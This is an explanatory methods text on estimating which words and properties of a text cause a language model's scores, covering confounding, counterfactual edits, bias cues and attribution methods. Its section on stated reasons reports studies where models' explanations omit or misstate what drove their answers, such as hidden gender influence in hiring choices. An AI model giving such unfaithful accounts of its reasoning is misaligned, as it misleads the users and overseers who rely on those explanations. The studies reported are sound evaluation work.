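Half of the advertisements are about policy, so attacks reduce turnout by 8 points on average. But suppose only a quarter of the attacking advertisements are about policy, compared with two thirds of the others. A researcher who compares average turnout for the two groups without accounting for whether the advertisements are about policy will find a drop of 10.7 points, even if viewers were assigned to advertisements at random.

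This corrects an impression left by Fong and Grimmer's own earlier paper, *Discovery of Treatments from Text Corpora* (2016). That paper proved that assigning texts at random is enough, but only by assuming that the measured properties captured everything in the text that affects readers. Without that assumption, the proof fails. In 29 of 51 text experiments published in two leading political science journals between 2015 and 2019, the property of interest may have been mixed up with another.

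The 2016 paper also explains why DLA's features are hard to treat as causes. It is hard to know what change in a text the presence or absence of a single word represents. Topics are difficult for a different reason. A text's topic shares add up to 100%, so raising one lowers others, and the effect of writing more about sleep depends on what the essay is then less about.

#### Adjusting for the rest of the text

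If the other properties matter, a researcher can try to measure them and hold them fixed. Fong and Grimmer advise starting with those that are common and likely to affect the outcome. They warn against holding fixed anything that results from the property being tested. For example, in a test of the word "hopeless", holding the essay's hopeless tone fixed would remove part of the effect the researcher wants to measure.

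Pryzant, Card and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Effects of Linguistic Properties*, use a language model to learn what to adjust for. They distinguish the property the writer intended, such as politeness, from the property the reader perceives, which is the one that affects the outcome. To estimate the effect of telling people to write politely, they have to assume that the text contains all the confounders, that readers perceive what writers intend, and that polite and impolite texts overlap in their other properties. Someone who only wants to know how a model responds to the words in a text does not need to assume that readers perceive what writers intend.

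One test of the method used Amazon music reviews with simulated sales, so the true effect was known. In the hardest case, a positive review reduced the chance of a click by 15 percentage points. An estimate that adjusted only for product type wrongly showed an increase of 6 points. Adjusting for the text as well brought the estimate to 0.5, give or take 1.3. This removed the false finding but still missed a large effect, mainly because the method identified positive reviews imperfectly, and such errors pull estimates towards zero. This problem matters less for a single word, since a computer can tell without error whether "tired" is in an essay.

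Fong and Grimmer object that nobody can hold a text fixed while varying one of its properties, because a given text either has the property or does not. A researcher can only hold fixed a summary of the rest of the text, so the result depends on that summary. Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael (2024), in *Isolated Causal Effects of Natural Language*, distinguish the natural effect of a property, which includes the effect of everything that normally comes with it, from its isolated effect, which is the effect of the property alone. A correlation from DLA is closer to the natural effect, while the psychologist is asking about the isolated effect.

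They show that the error caused by an incomplete summary is at most

σ × ν × C_Y × C_D

Here σ is the typical error when predicting the score from the word and the summary, and ν measures how hard it is to find comparable essays with and without the word. If the summary leaves a 50% chance that an essay contains "tired", ν is 2. If the summary predicts with 98% certainty whether the word is present, ν is about 7. C_Y and C_D are the researcher's assumptions about how much the omitted parts of the text would improve predictions of the score and of the word. A more detailed summary reduces σ because it predicts the score better, but it also tends to increase ν because it makes the word's presence easier to predict, so past some point adding detail makes the comparison worse.

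In *Causal Inference with Generative Artificial Intelligence*, Imai and Nakamura (2026) propose using a language model's own representation of a text to make such estimates. Whatever the method, these estimates are most valuable when nobody can change the text and ask again, as with voters or customers who have already responded.

### Words that go with disagreement

A clinic may care less about which words the model uses than about which words correlate with its mistakes. To find these, it can control for the writer's self-report score and test which words correlate with a model score higher or lower than the self-report predicts. Carpenter, Preotiuc-Pietro and colleagues did something similar with human judges in *Real Men Don't Say "Cute"*, looking for words and phrases that led people to guess a writer's gender, age, education or politics wrongly.

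Subtracting the self-report score from the model score and using the difference as the outcome gives misleading results when the model rarely gives extreme scores. Ganesan and colleagues report that 35% of writers gave themselves the maximum score for tiredness, while GPT-4 gave it to 0.4% of them. If GPT-4's totals had a standard deviation of 6, compared with 7.6 for self-report, and the two correlated at 0.71, the difference would correlate at about −0.62 with self-report. Almost any word typical of severe depression would then appear to make the model underestimate severity. Using the model score as the outcome and self-report as a covariate avoids this problem.

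The covariate is also imperfect, because a questionnaire measures depression with error. Westfall and Yarkoni (2016) show in *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think* that when researchers control for an imperfectly measured variable, part of the real variable is still free to vary, and anything that correlates with that part can look like an independent finding. In their simulations, the rate of false findings was highest with large samples and moderately reliable measures, approaching 100% in some cases.

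This problem can affect the depression scores. Suppose that people's true level of depression correlates at 0.30 with a word and at 0.80 with the model's score, and that the word and the score are related only through depression. If the questionnaire measured depression perfectly, the partial correlation between the word and the score, controlling for the questionnaire, would be zero. With a reliability of 0.79, roughly what the questionnaire had in that survey, it is 0.07. In 955 essays, a single test would find this significant more often than not. In 10,000 essays, the word would almost certainly pass even a Bonferroni correction for 1,000 tests, and the clinic would wrongly conclude that the model gives the word too much weight.

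Westfall and Yarkoni recommend structural equation models, which include the measurement error in the calculation. A simpler check is to work out how large a partial correlation the error alone could produce, and to take seriously only words whose partial correlations are clearly larger. The model still may not use those words, because "tired" and "hopeless" will probably occur together even among people with the same self-report score, so holding that score fixed does not separate them.

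Self-report also reflects things the writer left out of the essay. Controlling for an expert's score of the same essay instead avoids this problem and shows where the model differs from a person who had the same evidence. But experts also make errors, and they scored only 209 of the essays in Ganesan and colleagues' study. With 209 essays, a word tested as one of 1,000 would need a partial correlation of about 0.28 to be statistically significant, while one of ten words chosen in advance would need only about 0.19.

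## Experiments that change the text and rerun the model

Covariates can only adjust for things a researcher thought to measure. A researcher who can still run the model can test cues more directly by changing the text and seeing whether the score changes. Each cue from DLA then suggests a hypothesis, such as "without the word 'tired', this essay would have got a lower score".

### Choosing the edit

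A researcher can remove the word "tired" from an essay in several ways, and each tests a different hypothesis. Suppose the essay contains the sentence "I'm tired all the time and I've stopped cooking."

| Edit | Result | What a lower score would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the word | "I'm all the time and I've stopped cooking." | The word matters, or the broken sentence does |
| Use a synonym | "I'm worn out all the time and I've stopped cooking." | The choice of word matters even when the meaning is similar |
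| Use a more neutral word | "I'm busy all the time and I've stopped cooking." | Being tired counts for more than being busy |
| Rewrite without the symptom | "I've stopped cooking." | Mentioning tiredness matters, however the writer words it |

A model might give an essay the same score whether it says "tired" or "worn out", but a lower score when the essay no longer mentions tiredness. The model is then responding to the symptom rather than to the word "tired". The clinic that wanted to know whether patients who write "worn out" get lower scores than those who write "depressed" needs the synonym edit.

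Deleting words is the easiest edit to automate, but it often makes sentences ungrammatical, and deleting "not" reverses the meaning. A model may respond unpredictably to sentences that nobody would write. Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022) warn in *CEBaB* that methods that alter a model's input tend to produce implausible texts unless researchers control the changes carefully.

Replacing a word such as "tired" keeps the sentence grammatical, but no substitute is completely neutral. "Busy" could suggest stress or coping. If the score drops by 3 points with "busy" and by 1 with "late", the result depends on the substitute as well as on "tired", so it is better to try several.

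Rewriting produces the most natural text, and a language model can do it cheaply. But the rewriter may also correct spelling, soften the tone or shorten the essay. *RATE* (2024) addresses this problem for reward models, which score a chatbot's replies during training. A language model rewrites each text to change one property, then rewrites the result to change it back.

Suppose an essay scores 14, a rewrite that removes the tiredness scores 10, and a second rewrite that puts it back scores 12. The second rewrite should have scored 14 if only the tiredness had changed, so the rewriting changed something else that affected the score. Comparing the two rewrites gives tiredness an effect of 2 points, instead of the 4 points found by comparing the original with the first rewrite. This correction assumes that the second rewrite adds few side effects of its own.

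### Measuring the average change

For each essay that contains the word, the researcher scores the original and the edited version and subtracts:

change in essay i = average score of the edited version − average score of the original

average change = (1/n) × Σ (change in essay i)

Here n is the number of essays. Comparing each essay with its edited version cancels out the writer's age, style and other symptoms, provided the edit did not change them.

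The scores also vary from run to run. If repeated scores of one essay have a standard deviation of 1 point, the difference between one run of each version has a standard deviation of about 1.4 points, so a drop of 2 points in a single essay could easily be chance. Five runs of each version reduce the standard deviation of the difference to about 0.6. Averaging over 100 essays makes this noise very small, and most of the remaining uncertainty comes from essays responding differently to the edit. If the 100 changes have a standard deviation of 2 points, the average change has to be at least about 0.4 points to be significant in a single test.

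At temperature 0, repeated scores are nearly identical, so almost any change looks real. But a model may also respond to edits that should make no difference. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) criticises existing tests of models' explanations because they seldom measure this sensitivity separately. It cites evidence that even adding "Please answer this question" to a prompt can make a model less accurate. The edits to the cue therefore need a comparison with edits to unimportant words. A reasonable protocol would be:

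1. Choose the cues using one set of essays and test them on another. Write down the expected direction of each change beforehand.
2. For each cue, choose several control words that are about as common, belong to the same part of speech and do not correlate with the score. For "tired", these might include "late" and "local".
3. Edit the cue and a control word separately, in the same essay where possible, using the same kind of edit.
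4. Ask people who don't know which words are the cues to check the edited essays for grammar, meaning and realism. Apply the same rule for excluding bad edits to both groups.
5. Score every version several times with the same model, prompt and settings.
6. Subtract the average change for the control words from the average change for the cue, and correct for the number of cues tested.

If replacing "tired" lowers the score by 1.5 points and replacing control words lowers it by 0.5, the estimated effect of "tired" is 1 point. Testing 20 cues in 100 essays each, with three versions of every essay and five runs of each version, takes 30,000 runs, which is practical for most models but a lot for a slow or expensive one.

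### Where correlations and edits agree

The restaurant reviews in CEBaB let researchers compare correlations with the results of real edits. Abraham and colleagues started with 2,299 reviews and paid people to rewrite them as if one aspect of the meal had been different: the food, service, ambiance or noise. The resulting dataset has 15,089 texts, including the originals. Five people then labelled each text, and in 99% of the edits the majority agreed that the aspect had changed as intended.

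The researchers trained BERT, a small language model, to predict the number of stars. The table shows the average change when an aspect went from negative to positive.

| Aspect | Change in people's ratings (stars) | Change in BERT's ratings (stars) |
|---|---|---|
| Food | 1.84 | 1.90 |
| Service | 0.98 | 1.42 |
| Ambiance | 0.93 | 1.27 |
| Noise | 0.72 | 0.75 |

BERT ranked the aspects in the same order as people. Abraham and colleagues consider the two sets of figures well aligned, but BERT's ratings changed about 45% more than people's for service and 37% more for ambiance. An experiment can reveal this kind of overreaction even when the model responds to the right things.

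They also tested how well various methods could predict BERT's response to an edit without using the edited text. One method subtracts BERT's average rating of reviews with bad food from its average rating of reviews with good food. This measures a simple association, much like DLA with a single yes-or-no feature. It did worse than a regression on all four aspects together, and worse than comparing the original with a different review that had the same aspects as the edited text. The test put this method at a disadvantage because it measured errors review by review, while the method predicts the same change for every review. Still, the result supports checking a list of cues with a joint regression before spending money on edits.

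Correlations and edits are most likely to agree when a word states a symptom plainly and nothing else in the essay repeats it. Repetition is one of several reasons, besides confounding, that they can disagree. If an essay contains both "hopeless" and "no point in anything", removing either one might leave the score at 14, while removing both lowers it to 10. Editing one phrase at a time would then show no effect for either, even though DLA may be correct to list both. Experiments should therefore also edit related cues together.

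An average can also hide effects in opposite directions. Replacing "sleep" with "work" might lower the score of an essay that says "I can't sleep" and raise the score of one that says "I sleep well". If these changes cancel out, the average is zero even though the word affects the score of every essay, so the researcher should look at the individual changes as well as their average.

### Whether a model's stated reasons match what changes its answers

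The same edits can test a model's explanation of its answer. If the explanation correctly attributes a score to hopelessness, removing the hopelessness from the text should change the score, while removing something not mentioned in the explanation should not.

In an example from *Walk the Talk?* (Matton, Ness and colleagues, 2025), GPT-3.5 chose a 26-year-old woman over a 54-year-old man for a nursing job in 74% of 100 trials. Its explanations often mentioned skills and age but never gender. When the researchers swapped only the candidates' genders, GPT-3.5 chose the 54-year-old, now a woman, 70% of the time, and its explanations still never mentioned gender.

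Their method applies this idea to every concept in a question. A second language model lists the concepts, such as the candidates' ages, and writes versions of the question that remove or replace each one. The researchers collect 50 answers to each version and measure how far the answers shift using the Kullback-Leibler divergence:

effect = Σ p(answer, edited) × ln [ p(answer, edited) / p(answer, original) ]

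The effect is 0 if the edit makes no difference. For the nurses, it is 0.70 × ln(0.70/0.26) + 0.30 × ln(0.30/0.74), or about 0.42. The researchers then measure how often the explanations imply that each concept mattered. Faithfulness is the correlation between the effects and these frequencies across concepts. Because one question contains too few concepts for a reliable correlation, the researchers use a statistical model to pool information across questions.

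| Model | Faithfulness on social bias questions (90% interval) | Faithfulness on medical questions (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 (0.42 to 1.00) | 0.50 (0.18 to 0.77) |
| GPT-4o | 0.56 (0.24 to 0.86) | 0.34 (0.05 to 0.65) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.62 (0.28 to 0.91) | 0.30 (0.01 to 0.59) |

With only 30 questions of each type, the intervals are wide and the ranking of the models is uncertain. The individual cases are more informative. One medical question described a 19-year-old woman who had collapsed at cheerleading practice, insisted she was fat and refused food. The table gives the results for Claude 3.5 Sonnet when it chose a long-term treatment.

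| Information removed | Effect on the answer | Explanations that treated it as a reason |
|---|---|---|
| Her mental state on arrival ("alert and oriented") | 0.32 | 0% |
| Her vital signs on arrival | 0.07 | 100% |
| Her refusal of further treatment | 0.10 | 96% |

A doctor who relied on the explanations would have thought that the vital signs mattered and the patient's mental state did not.

The researchers' findings depended on how they edited the text. One question described a rich man and a low-income man helping at a bake sale and asked which was generally incompetent. GPT-4o nearly always answered that this could not be determined, and it explained that the question was ambiguous. When the researchers removed the information about wealth, it frequently chose the man who had asked for help. The wealth information had apparently made it more cautious, but its explanations did not include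 this. When the researchers instead swapped which man was rich, they found a bias in both GPT-4o and GPT-3.5, which were more likely to choose the man asking for help if he was rich.

Matton and colleagues acknowledge that the second language model sometimes made errors and that the method can fail when concepts are correlated. These are also the main problems with editing essays.

Another approach inserts text instead of removing it. The researcher adds a word or phrase, records whether the answer changes and whether the explanation mentions the addition, and calculates the correlation between these two yes-or-no results across many examples. Suppose 40 of 200 insertions change the answer. If the explanations mention 30 of those 40 and 40 of the other 160, the correlation is about 0.42. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) adapts this test for training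 by rewarding a model for mentioning an insertion if and only if the insertion changed the answer.

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) provides evidence in favour of explanations. It tests whether a model's explanation helps a second model predict how the first will answer a related question. For example, someone could read a model's reasons for judging one patient to be at risk of heart disease and then predict its judgement of a similar patient. The explanations improved the predictions for every model in the study.

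This is compatible with Matton and colleagues' findings. An explanation based on skills and age may predict most hiring decisions correctly and still hide the effect of gender. The explanations can probably give a clinic a rough idea of how its model behaves, but they are not enough to rule out a particular bias.

Deleting the passages a model quotes, and separately deleting similar passages it didn't quote, would test whether the quoted passages affected its score. If the prompt asks for quotations, the model may quote a different passage after the edit. If the score stays the same and the new quotation describes the same symptom, the deleted passage may still have mattered, because the essay contained the evidence twice.

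### When an edit carries other features with it

Researchers often test for bias by adding text that indicates a person's race or gender. In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) tested whether different cues to the same group give the same result. They used 14.8 million prompts asking three models, including GPT-5.2, for medical, salary or legal advice. The prompts indicated the user's race through a first name, African American English, earlier conversations or an explicit statement. Race should not have affected the right answer to any question.

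The changes in the models' answers depended more on the type of racial cue than on the race it indicated. If the models had responded to race itself, every cue to the same race should have changed the answers in a similar way. Changes produced by different lists of names correlated at about 0.99, but changes produced by dialect correlated at only about 0.49 with those from other cues. When the type of cue stayed the same and the race was switched, the correlation was 0.98.

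Conclusions about bias also varied with the cue. In eight of the nine combinations of model and type of advice, results from at least one cue suggested that Black users got higher outcomes than white users, and results from another suggested the opposite. A study that used only one cue would have reached a different conclusion from the majority of cues about a third of the time.

One reason is that each cue also changed other features of the prompt. Adding earlier conversations made it harder to read, and translating it into African American English made it easier. Reading difficulty was a significant predictor of the answers in all nine combinations, although some effects were small. For GPT-5.2, each additional school grade of difficulty was associated with a $254 lower recommended salary and a change of only 0.2 percentage points in its legal answers.

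When asked to guess the user's race, OLMo-2, an open model, never inferred from the dialect that the user was Black. Yet dialect changed its answers more than it changed the other models' answers. OLMo-2 seems to have responded to the wording without identifying the user's race.

An edit meant to add tiredness to an essay can also change its formality. "I am experiencing persistent fatigue" is more formal than "I'm so tired", so a difference in score could come from the formality. Tonneau and colleagues recommend using several realistic cues, reporting the result for each, and checking what else each one changes.

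#### A lexical balance check

One way to check is to compare the vocabulary of the two versions, which amounts to DLA with the version as the outcome. *Lost in Delusion* (Aquilina, Nihalani and colleagues, 2026) makes this comparison with fixed word lists. A language model played users whose distress worsened over 16 messages, until they expressed thoughts of harming themselves or others. In one version of each conversation, the user also had a delusional belief, for example that the chatbot was conscious.

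Adding delusions to the simulated users made some chatbots much less safe. In the most serious phase, OLMo-3-7B directed distressed users to professional or social support in 37.2% of its replies, but in only 8.3% when the user was also delusional. This may be because the simulated users talked less plainly about harm when they were delusional.

Aquilina and colleagues compared 14,400 user messages. Their measure runs from −1 to 1, and positive values mean a feature was more common in the delusional messages.

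| Feature, in the most serious phase | Difference |
|---|---|
| "You" | 0.62 |
| Message length | 0.31 |
| Words expressing certainty | 0.18 |
| Keywords for suicidal thoughts | 0.08 |
| Tentative words | −0.14 |
| "I" | −0.15 |

Keywords for suicidal thoughts were slightly more common in the delusional messages, so a shortage of them cannot explain the chatbots' failures. But the messages differed in other ways, so the researchers repeated the analysis with those features as covariates. Delusions reduced referrals to support more in the most serious phase than when distress was mild. The odds ratio for this difference was 0.40 after controlling for message length and 0.53 after adding the keywords and LIWC categories. A ratio of 1 would mean that delusions had the same effect in both cases.

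The researchers conclude that differences in vocabulary and style do not account for their main findings. The result is good evidence that word counts are not the whole explanation. But the effect shrank, and word lists miss much of what changes between two conversations. Controlling for certainty may also remove part of the effect they wanted to measure, because certainty is part of what makes a false belief a delusion.

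### Recognising a risk and responding to it

An edit can change a model's reply without changing its judgement of risk. In a separate set of conversations, Aquilina and colleagues told the models to assess the user's distress before replying. During the most serious phase, the models gave the highest distress rating to 94% to 100% of messages without delusions and 88% to 99% of messages with them. The models detected the distress about equally often with and without delusions, but some did not act on it. DLA of these ratings would have found little, because they hardly varied.

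In *Risk and Refusal*, Goel, Shimgekar and colleagues (2026) kept the user's text the same and changed the instructions. They gave eight models social media posts about suicidal thoughts and self-harm. Each prompt included labels describing the signs of risk in the post, guidance developed with clinicians on how to respond, both, or neither. A language model checked each reply for 29 possible problems, such as overlooking the person's distress or giving false information. The table shows the percentage of replies to about 1,500 Reddit posts that had at least one problem.

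| Model | Neither | Labels | Guidance | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 39.4 | 56.7 | 3.1 | 2.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 55.5 | 71.8 | 2.6 | 2.7 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 48.8 | 49.9 | 2.7 | 2.1 |
| Gemini-3.8-Flash | 17.8 | 18.6 | 2.2 | 1.9 |

On the Reddit posts, the labels significantly increased problems for four of the eight models and significantly reduced them for none. Results on the other two collections were mixed. If the models had replied badly because they failed to notice the risk, the labels should have helped. Guidance significantly reduced problems in 22 of the 24 pairs of model and collection.

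This suggests that recognising a risk is not enough for a good reply, but the conditions differed in more than one way. The prompt with labels also told the model to be "safety-aware" and not to mention the labels. The prompt with only guidance told the model to assess the level of risk before replying, so that prompt's success may partly come from better recognition of risk.

The study used the same posts in every condition, so it cannot show which words led a model to recognise the risk. It did record whether each reply acknowledged a risk of suicide or self-harm. A researcher could edit phrases in the posts, rerun the model and use the same measure as the outcome.

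### Features that describe and features that predict

In a substitution experiment reported in *Disentangling the Interpretive and Predictive Roles of LIWC*, Yeh, Chandra and colleagues (2026) changed the numbers a classifier receives rather than the words in a text. They wanted to know whether LIWC categories help detect depression when a classifier already has modern representations of speech or text, which are long lists of numbers computed by neural networks. They used five collections of interviews and other recordings in English and Chinese, with 52 to 275 participants each.

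One experiment compared the real LIWC values with three substitutes. The first mixed the categories mathematically, so that no number stood for a named category. The second gave each participant someone else's values. The third drew random values for each category from its real distribution. If the real values predict depression better than someone else's do, the classifier is using information about that person.

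Performance was measured by macro-F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and reflects how well a classifier identifies both depressed and non-depressed people. Adding LIWC raised macro-F1 by 0.002 with one set of representations and lowered it by 0.008 with another. Using people's real LIWC values instead of someone else's raised it by 0.008 with the first set and lowered it by 0.001 with the second. None of these differences was significant after correction.

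With five collections, the test could not have found a significant difference. There are 32 possible combinations of positive and negative differences, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2/32, or 0.0625. The small size of the estimates is therefore more informative than the lack of significance. When the researchers shuffled a standard text representation in the same way, the difference was 0.082, so the procedure can produce much larger differences than it did for LIWC.

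The LIWC categories still described how the groups talked. In the two collections of English interviews, depressed participants tended to use more words for negative emotion, the body, and death or risk. The other representations probably already contained most of this information, so the LIWC categories added little. A list of cues from DLA can also describe how groups talk while adding little to the other representations.

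### Attribution methods

DLA finds patterns across many texts, whereas attribution methods divide the model's output for a single text among its words. SHAP, one of the most widely used attribution methods, hides different combinations of words and reruns the model. A word's SHAP value is the average change in the model's output when that word is restored, taken over every order in which the words could be restored.

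Suppose only two words in a text affect the score. With both hidden the score is 4, with only "tired" visible it is 6, with only "hopeless" visible it is 10, and with both visible it is 11. Restoring "tired" adds 2 points if it comes first and 1 point if it comes second, so its value is the average, 1.5. Restoring "hopeless" adds 6 points if it comes first and 5 if it comes second, so its value is 5.5. The two values add up to 7, the difference between 11 and 4. Deleting one word at a time from the full text would give values of 1 and 5, which leaves 1 point of that difference unexplained.

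The number of possible combinations of hidden words doubles with each word in the text, so nobody can test them all for a 100-word essay. The software instead samples combinations or hides groups of neighbouring words together. Hiding words, like deleting them, produces unnatural text.

In *Incorporating Word Count Information into Depression Risk Summary Generation*, Preiss and Chen (2024) used SHAP to find evidence for suicide risk in Reddit posts. They trained a classifier to assign one of four risk levels, then extracted the phrases that contributed most to the highest predicted level. They checked 136 of these phrases by hand and judged 88% acceptable. Another 6% did not seem relevant to suicide risk, and most of the rest were too short to mean much.

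This check shows that the phrases looked sensible to a reader, but it doesn't show that they were the right evidence. The classifier was correct on only 51% of posts in a balanced set, where guessing would get 25%, so a sensible-looking phrase may often have supported a wrong answer.

Preiss and Chen caution that SHAP values show correlations between words and risk categories. SHAP values are calculated by changing the classifier's input, so they reflect how the classifier responds. But the classifier learned from correlations between people's words and their risk labels. A high value for "alone" therefore means that the word raised the prediction for that post, not that being alone raised the writer's risk.

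Integrated gradients is a faster method that requires access to the model's internal calculations. It represents the text as numbers, starts from a blank baseline and moves towards the real text in small steps. At each step it measures how sensitive the output is to each number:

attribution = (x − x₀) × average of ∂F/∂x along the path from x₀ to x

Here x is one of the numbers representing a word, x₀ is its baseline value and F is the model's output. A word's attribution is the sum of the attributions for its numbers. The points along the path do not correspond to real words, so the result depends on a comparison with texts that cannot exist. Abraham and colleagues note that the method has a natural causal interpretation, but that methods of this kind are hard to connect to concepts that are not simple properties of the input. For example, it may be easy to analyse the model's representation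 of "tired" this way, but not a tone of resentment spread over a whole essay.

The next table compares the methods for 955 essays. It assumes 500 runs per essay for SHAP, 50 steps per essay for integrated gradients, and the edit protocol described earlier.

| Method | Approximate cost | Access needed | What it estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| DLA | 955 runs | Scores only | Which words go with higher or lower scores across essays |
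| Edits | 1,500 runs per cue | Ability to rerun the model | How a particular change to the text changes the score |
| SHAP | 477,500 runs | Ability to rerun the model | How much each word contributes to one score, compared with hiding it |
| Integrated gradients | 47,750 runs, each with an additional backward calculation | The model's internal weights | How much each word contributes to one score, compared with a blank baseline |

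Researchers usually can't use integrated gradients on a model that a company runs on its own servers, and SHAP requires many model runs. A researcher could run SHAP on a sample of 50 essays, which would take 25,000 runs, and average each word's values. If "tired" correlates strongly with the scores but its average SHAP value is close to zero, the model is probably responding to something else that tends to appear with it. The individual values are worth checking before drawing that conclusion, because large positive and negative values can cancel out in the average.
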